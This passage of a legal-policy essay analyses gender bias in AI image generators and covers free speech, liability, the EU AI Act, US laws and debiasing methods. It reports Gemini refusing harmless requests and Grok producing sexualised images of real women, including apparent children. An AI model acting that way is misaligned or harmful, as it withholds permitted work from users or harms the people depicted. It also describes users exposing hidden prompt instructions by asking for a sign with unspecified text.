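Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who intends to communicate something. They relied on a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged the public to hear him talk. The appeals court in that case doubted that a cat has free speech rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company called the comparison "misplaced".

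The usual reply is that the rights belong to people who use the machine. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology trade association NetChoice, gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights even though Americans have a right to read him. The free speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if output is unprotected, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

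Barthold also claims rights for developers, who he says make expressive choices when they select training data or decide how strongly a chatbot should contradict its users. Megan Iorio, of the privacy group EPIC, told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not. A Verfassungsblog (2025) essay on *Garcia* likewise argues that the First Amendment may protect some AI output but not all of it.

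Applied to the invented generator, Iorio's distinction has the odd result that the argument from developers' expression protects a correction better than it protects the original skew. Nobody decided that 92 of the generator's 100 chief executives should be men. The user typed two neutral words, and the provider left a pattern from the training data in place. If the provider adds an instruction to show more women, it makes a deliberate choice about how to portray society, which looks much more like an editor's judgment.

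Users' rights cover both, but they offer little support for features the user did not want. Someone who asks for a picture of a woman eating a pizza has an interest in receiving that picture, but hardly any interest in the woman being shown without clothes.

Even if pictures count as speech, some equality claims could survive. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodations law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. An AI provider could cite that case against an order to generate more images of female executives. But the designer had said she would work for gay clients on other projects, and the Court relied on the difference between refusing a message and refusing a customer. *303 Creative* helps a selfie app that undresses its female customers less, because the app treats them worse than its male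 customers.

The courts may have to answer the speech question first in a case about images. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate parts to a picture that did not show them, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content. On 4 September a federal judge declined to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge relied mainly on the company's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the company's constitutional argument was likely to succeed. The company has appealed.

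Minnesota's law is easier to defend than Indianapolis's was. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), it concerns nude images of real people, so each violation has an identifiable victim. It also does not depend on whether a picture presents women as equals. For the same reasons, it does not help someone who objects to how a generator portrays imaginary women.

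### When a correction counts as distortion

If AI output did not count as speech, one government could order providers to balance how their images depict people, and the next could forbid it. The US government already discourages some corrections, though so far mainly through its decisions about what to buy.

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the ways diversity policies distort AI. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers to factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

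The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. But the rules cover models that generate "natural-language responses", and they leave open whether agencies should apply them to other kinds of AI. They probably cover a chatbot that also generates images, but may not cover a system that only generates images.

The best argument for the order is about trust, and people can accept it whatever they think of diversity policies. A pupil who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers wants to know what they looked like. If the provider has secretly told its model to vary their race, she learns something false and has no way of noticing. Because the same instruction reaches every user, a few employees can change how millions of people imagine the past. Easterbrook feared a government that decides which view of women people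 may see. A private company with that much influence raises some of the same worry, although the First Amendment does not restrain it. An agency may also reasonably require a tool it buys for factual work to be accurate.

This argument is convincing for named historical figures. It is much weaker when the prompt is "a judge", because the uncorrected picture may be less accurate than the corrected one. Xiang cites a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 3% of the judges that an image generator drew, compared with 34% of actual American judges. Raising the share to 34% would make the pictures more accurate. Even a 50% share, which the order's supporters would presumably call ideological, would be closer to the real figure than the uncorrected output was, differing from it by 16 points instead of 31.

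The order's supporters have a better case about chief executives. If the prompt refers to the heads of Fortune 500 companies, the invented generator's 8% is nearly right and an even split is far too high. Someone who believes in substantive equality might still prefer the even split, but she would have to defend it as a better default rather than a more accurate one.

Disclosure could partly satisfy both sides. The order tells officials to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results. A provider could state next to its prompt box that its model shows women and men equally often unless the user specifies otherwise. The pupil would then know that the equal numbers came from a default setting, and the provider could keep that default.

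The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed extending the idea beyond government purchasing. Its draft policy statement of July 2026 argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' output to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The firm expects companies to object that "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" have no clear definition and that the policy would penalise particular views about fairness. It expects the FTC to reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Civil rights groups led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law have asked the agency to withdraw the statement.

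The companies' objection is a serious one, because the FTC would have to decide which corrections are ideological, and *Hudnut* is a warning against officials choosing between views of the sexes. The deception theory is sounder if it applies to every hidden objective. As Arnold & Porter describe it, a company may break the law when it steers output towards goals that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. A person who asks for a picture of a woman eating a pizza does not expect the provider to have optimised it for the preferences behind PickScore. The provider could reply that it was aiming for quality and that the nudity was an accident, but this would be less persuasive if the provider had seen the results of an audit and changed nothing.

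## Responsibility, AI-specific rules and remedies

A provider that ignores poor audit results is easy to blame, but other organisations usually shape the image too. Suppose a hospital employee making a poster to recruit surgeons types "a woman surgeon at work" into a design company's app, which runs on another company's image model. The app produces a young woman in scrubs smiling at the camera beside an operating table. If the employee had asked for a man, the image would have shown him operating.

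### Who controls the bias

| Stage | Who controls it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and captions | The provider | Which pictures the model learns from, and how much each one counts |
| Tuning for quality | The provider | The reward model that scores the pictures |
| Turning noise into a picture | Whoever runs the model, here the provider | The steps in which the layout forms |
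| Product settings | The design company, as deployer | Hidden instructions, filters, and how many pictures the user can choose from |
| Prompt and selection | The employee | The wording, and whether to try again |
| Publication | The hospital | Whether the poster goes up |

The employee makes the final decision but has the least information, because she never sees the picture of the man. The provider can compare thousands of pictures, but it doesn't know that this one is for a recruitment poster. The design company knows more about its customers and can change the instructions, but it can't intervene in the early steps of generation, which matter most here. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a generator settles most of the layout, including whether the woman works or poses, in the first 10% to 20% of its steps.

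Some researchers would place most of the duty on deployers. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) describes attempts to remove racial bias from language models by switching off parts of the network. No "bias neuron" affected every situation equally, so a repair that worked in one setting did not carry over well to others. The paper concludes that rules for specific uses are more effective than general duties on the model's developer.

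In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view, starting from the idea that fairness depends on context. They point out that a model altered to never produce racist language may no longer help researchers find old property deeds that barred Black buyers. They propose that providers disclose who uses their models and study how training choices affect later uses, and that deployers test their own products.

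These arguments are weaker in the surgeon example. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the posing in all four generators they tested, across 20 occupations, with one change to how the model produces images. A provider could make that change without knowing anything about the hospital. Raman and colleagues also accept that providers should fix clear and egregious problems, which would presumably include unrequested nudity.

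### Joint and several liability

EU discrimination law mainly targets the organisation that uses a system (the deployer), and it does not require fault. Hacker and colleagues think a deployer should not be able to blame its AI system, just as an employer cannot blame its staff. They would also hold the provider responsible, since it often caused the problem and earns money from the model. They propose joint and several liability, so the victim could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays could recover a share from the other.

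The choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability matters when one company cannot pay. Suppose a selfie app generates a nude image of a woman, and a court awards her €10,000, assigning 70% of the responsibility to the app's owner and 30% to the provider. The owner is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she gets €3,000. Under joint and several liability, she gets the full €10,000 from the provider, which is unlikely to recover the owner's €7,000 share.

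*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, supports a similar rule for negligence cases. It describes "blame leakage", in which jurors shift some fault from the AI system to its user, who may be unable to pay. The results also suggest that jurors would not find an innocent company at fault just to get the victim compensated. This finding does not fully apply to European discrimination cases, because a company there can be liable without having been careless.

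The study concedes that the rule could burden small developers and slow their work. Hacker and colleagues expect the companies to divide the cost according to their agreement or their degree of fault, but a large provider can write terms that make a small design company reimburse it for everything. The victim would still have a defendant able to pay, but the provider would have less reason to improve its model. A provider also cannot recall every copy of a model it has released for anyone to download.

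A milder alternative would be to hold providers liable only after a warning. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. (Hacker and colleagues connect the judgment with Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, but the claimants were a businessman and his company, and Wulff brought a separate case.) Under a similar rule for generators, the tester could send the provider her counts, and the provider would then have to make reasonable efforts to fix the problem.

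Zollo and colleagues note that American civil rights law has traditionally focused on deployers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant's claim against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplies software that screens applications, had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday was liable, although *Breaking Down Bias* treats the decision as a ruling that it was. It is unclear whether the reasoning could extend to a company that supplies a general-purpose model to Workday.

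Adding defendants does not help a claimant who has suffered no legal wrong. Hacker and colleagues would therefore widen what counts as a legal wrong, and they cite *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) in support. The US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, because separation gave Black children a feeling of inferiority. Hacker and colleagues stress that the harms are not comparable, and use the case only to show that courts can recognise an intangible injury. The analogy is still strained, because the provider has turned nobody away, unlike the schools in *Brown*, which turned away identifiable children.

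The EU's new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, including software, but discrimination alone does not create liability under it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### The EU AI Act

Regulators can often enforce safety rules before anyone has suffered harm, so such rules seem a natural option when no victim can be identified. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a safety law. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

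Every such provider must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training material. Most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the models are among the most powerful. The documentation must cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data "where applicable", but none of these duties requires the provider to reduce a bias it finds.

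The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the possible risks.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, but its drafters and civil society groups disagreed about how it should treat discrimination. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, objected that the draft had moved discrimination to an optional list. CDT blamed a narrow reading under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the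 responsible EU commissioner, argued that once a model counts as systemic, its provider must assess risks to fundamental rights without a further test of severity.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories to the final code of July 2025 have to look for several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The code gives non-discrimination as an example. But only four risks always require full treatment: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a provider considers stereotypes and decides they are not a systemic risk, it may not have to do anything more.

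The Act's definition would help that provider, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already drawing too few women as engineers years ago, so this bias is hardly specific to those models. Wide reach alone does not meet that condition, though it is the better argument for including the bias, since the definition also mentions effects that spread at scale.

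The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) concerns models with systemic risk, not AI systems, so it does not cover the hidden instructions in a design company's app.

The Act's clearest rule on bias, Article 10, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases and take measures against them. It covers a system that ranks applicants for a surgeon's job, but not a general image generator. Amendments passed in July 2026 have delayed it. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the high-risk duties for areas such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Hacker and colleagues would extend Article 10 to all general-purpose models, though they admit that nobody can predict a model's output from its training data alone.

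Since 2 December 2026, even output from generators that were on the market before August 2026 has had to carry a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial. This requirement will probably do little to counter stereotypes, because labels made no clear difference to viewers in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, and negative effects relating to gender-based violence. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable measures to reduce these risks. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can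 impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's Digital Services Act does not require proof that an image led to a woman losing or being refused a job, and it does not exclude media content. If a large platform built the hypothetical image generator into its service, the Commission could ask whether the company had measured the gap in clothing and what it had done about it. In 2024, the Commission asked Microsoft for information about the risks of generative AI in its search engine, Bing.

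The company still has a great deal of discretion, because it chooses how to measure the risk and the law sets no baseline for depictions of chief executives or anyone else. Standalone image apps are usually neither platforms nor search engines, and many have far fewer than 45 million users. The Act's rules on removing content also depend on other laws to define what is illegal, so, as Hacker and colleagues observe, they add no protection against a stereotype that is lawful in the country concerned.

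### American laws on consequential decisions

State legislators in the United States have mostly regulated decisions. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 state and federal bills from 2022 to 2024, of which 44 expressly aimed to reduce bias. The bills restrict certain uses, require procedures such as notice or human review, limit input data, or require outputs to be tested and adjusted. The last approach was the most common. Many of the bills cover "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, housing or education.

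Colorado's 2024 law, the best-known example, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but only in systems that played a substantial part in consequential decisions. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law is narrower, relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, and takes effect in January 2027.

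Other states differ on whether unequal effects are enough to break the law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers, whereas a Texas law that took effect the same day requires intent to discriminate. The federal government opposes much of this legislation, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results.

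Neither version of Colorado's law would cover the hospital's poster, because the poster isn't used to decide anything about an applicant. The law could apply if the hospital used a chatbot to choose whom to interview. These laws let regulators act without waiting for someone to sue, but the laws apply only when there is a decision about a person.

### Grok and sexual images of real people

Lawmakers have moved much faster on sexual images of real people. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok publicly posted the resulting images, many of which showed the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared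 to show children.

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. A few days later, it announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general then opened one too. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to determine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February.

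In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not make it a crime to generate them, and its definition of an intimate image would not cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini.

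The EU has gone further by regulating the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also delayed the high-risk duties, added a ban on "nudification" to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits.

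A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of producing them.

The part of the ban that applies to providers may cover cases like Heikkilä's Lensa avatars, which older laws missed. If an app today depicted its customers undressed as often as Lensa did, the results would be foreseeable and reproducible, and customers who consent to a portrait have not explicitly consented to a topless one. The company could still argue that a stylised avatar is not "realistic".

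The table compares how the two laws would probably apply:

| Picture | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| A user has a tool undress a photograph of a real woman and posts the realistic result | Covers the user; the platform must remove it on request | Covers the tool's provider if safeguards are inadequate |
| A selfie app sends a customer a realistic topless picture of herself | No, because nobody has published it | Probably covers the provider, if safeguards are inadequate |
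| A chatbot shows a real woman in an ordinary bikini | No | Probably not |
| A generator shows an invented woman naked when asked for someone eating a pizza | No | No |

Both laws depend on identity and consent, so their limits are clear. A court can ask who the woman is and whether she agreed, without deciding what a picture conveys about women in general. But an invented woman has no identity and cannot refuse consent, so neither law prohibits the last picture in the table, however often the generator produces it.

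A rule covering images of invented women would need a different test, and the most promising is whether the image matches the user's request. If a user asks for a woman eating a pizza and the image shows her nude, the nudity is a defect. EU consumer law already requires digital content to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A customer could use that law to demand a correction or a partial refund, whatever the sex of the person depicted. But the claim would be about a faulty product, and equality would play no part in it.

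### Changing the training data or the prompt

The most obvious way to correct a generator is to balance its training data. If 8% of the pictures captioned "chief executive" show women, a developer can count each of those 6.25 times and each picture of a man 0.54 times, so that both sexes have equal weight. Developers can also train an existing model further on a small, carefully chosen set of pictures.

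Weighting changes how much the model learns from each picture but not what the pictures show. If the women in them are posing, those poses will count 6.25 times as much in training. A developer would have to find new pictures of women at work and decide what counts as balanced for every occupation.

Rewriting the prompt is much cheaper. The app adds a hidden instruction before the request reaches the model. OpenAI began doing this in 2022 for DALL·E 2, an early image generator. Users exposed the practice by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, and words such as "female" and "black" sometimes appeared on the sign.

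The best-known failure came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot applied such an instruction to requests where the historical facts determined who should appear. It drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, and a woman as pope. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the company's tuning had not accounted for cases where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August.

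Gemini's error was to correct depictions without regard to context. The prompt "a soldier" leaves the person's sex and ethnicity open, but "a German soldier in 1943" mostly settles them. Developers can try to make a system distinguish such prompts, but it will make mistakes. If 1% of a million prompts are historical and the system misjudges 5% of those, it will distort 500 pictures. That error rate may be acceptable for a free image app but not for a history textbook.

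Rewriting prompts also does little to change how people are posed. When Chakraborty and colleagues added an instruction to their prompts, they removed only 14% to 18% of the effect of naming an occupation on how women and men appeared.

### Correcting a picture as it forms

Their own method intervenes while the model draws. An image generator of this type removes noise in a series of steps, and at each step it predicts how the picture should change. For a request such as "a woman working as a chef", the method makes two predictions during the first K steps, one for a woman and one for a man, and follows their average:

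prediction = ½ (prediction for a woman chef) + ½ (prediction for a man chef).

After step K, the generator uses only the prediction for a woman. The early steps fix the layout, so the woman appears in a kitchen scene that suits either sex, and the later steps make her recognisably a woman. K has to be large enough for the shared layout to form but small enough to leave steps for the requested sex to appear. The researchers set K between 6 of 28 steps and 20 of 50, depending on the generator.

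They compared the method with five others on new pairs of pictures. The ranges cover their four generators, but BiasMap, which looks for hidden associations with traits such as sex inside the model, ran on only one:

| Method | Share of the occupation-related gap left | Pictures showing the requested sex | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 82–86% | 97–100% | 1.0 |
| Starting from "a person" | 61–69% | 89–91% | 1.0 |
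| Starting from one fixed sex | 55–63% | 76–82% | 1.0 |
| BiasMap (one generator) | 91% | 93% | Not given |
| Steering away from listed stereotypes | 71–129% | 95–99% | 3–5 |
| Averaging both sexes early | 28–42% | 95–100% | 1.2 |

A figure above 100% means that the differences grew. In some pictures, steering reversed the stereotype, so that the man posed instead of the woman. If a score lets these reversals cancel out the original stereotype, steering can appear successful, as it did on one generator. A regulator who sets a target for bias would need to avoid using such a score.

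Averaging is the most convincing of these methods, but it has important limits. It reduced the age gap by 29% to 40%, but differences in expression and clothing by only 13% to 28%, because those form later. It is therefore a poor remedy for revealing clothes. It also doesn't address how many women appear when the prompt doesn't specify sex. Like the original audit, these measurements depend mainly on one AI labeller.

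### Meta's settlement as a model

An order to correct output has a precedent in American housing law. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over Facebook's housing advertisements, alleging, among other things, that its algorithms disproportionately showed advertisements for homes in mostly Black areas to Black users and advertisements for homes in mostly white areas to white users. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it and adjusts further delivery to make the two groups more similar.

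The agreement required the difference between the sexes to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing advertisements that enough people had seen by the end of 2023. For estimated race and ethnicity, the target was 81% of those advertisements. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court supervised the agreement until June 2026.

This kind of relief suits generators because nobody had to find the cause of the skew inside the algorithm. Meta had to change the results and prove that it had done so. But the targets used the eligible audience as a baseline, and pictures of chief executives have no such baseline.

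A settlement could limit how often women are shown in revealing clothes by using pictures of men as the comparison. Unless the user asks for such clothes, they could appear in no more than 5% of the pictures of either sex at work, and the rates for women and men could differ by at most 3 percentage points. The 5% limit would stop the provider from complying just by showing more men in revealing clothes. A reviewer who generated 1,000 pictures of each sex could measure the difference to within about 2 percentage points.

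American courts might object to adjustments that take sex or race into account. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues for a narrow reading of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of its racially unequal results. The objection should be weaker when a generator shows fewer women in revealing clothes, because this takes nothing from any man, whereas the firefighters in *Ricci* lost their chance of promotion.

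### Audits, randomisation and a permitted range

Hacker and colleagues propose amending the AI Act to require every provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of the model's size, to test for biased output and reduce it. This is their most useful proposal, since ordinary users cannot see the pattern of bias. Raman and colleagues warn against fixed targets, such as a rule that one group must appear at least 80% as often as another. They recommend that both the company and outsiders test the model before and after release, using real and invented requests.

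A law on audits would have to set some of the method in advance, so that providers cannot choose only the tests they pass. It should cover both the finished app and the model.

With randomisation, the system chooses a person's sex by chance whenever the prompt doesn't specify it. An app that shows four pictures at once could go further and always include two women and two men. The method is simple and easy to check, but someone still has to choose the probabilities, and it can go badly wrong with historical prompts, as it did with Gemini. It also doesn't change how women are depicted, so they would still be shown posing.

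Hacker and colleagues prefer what they call a corridor of permissible output. A provider would offer deployers several levels of inclusiveness, and the law would set a minimum that also excludes toxic or discriminatory content. A newspaper writing about male-dominated boards could choose a realistic setting, while a school could choose an even split of men and women. Hacker and colleagues consider a single mandatory standard of inclusive content largely unsuitable for general law, partly because of free speech.

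The corridor allows for disagreement about the right baseline better than a fixed number would. But a legislature would have to set its minimum, and an indifferent deployer would probably keep the provider's default. The minimum would be easiest to justify if it dealt with how people appear, for example by ruling out nudity that nobody requested. For the number of women among depicted chief executives, I would start with a duty to publish the default and let users change it.
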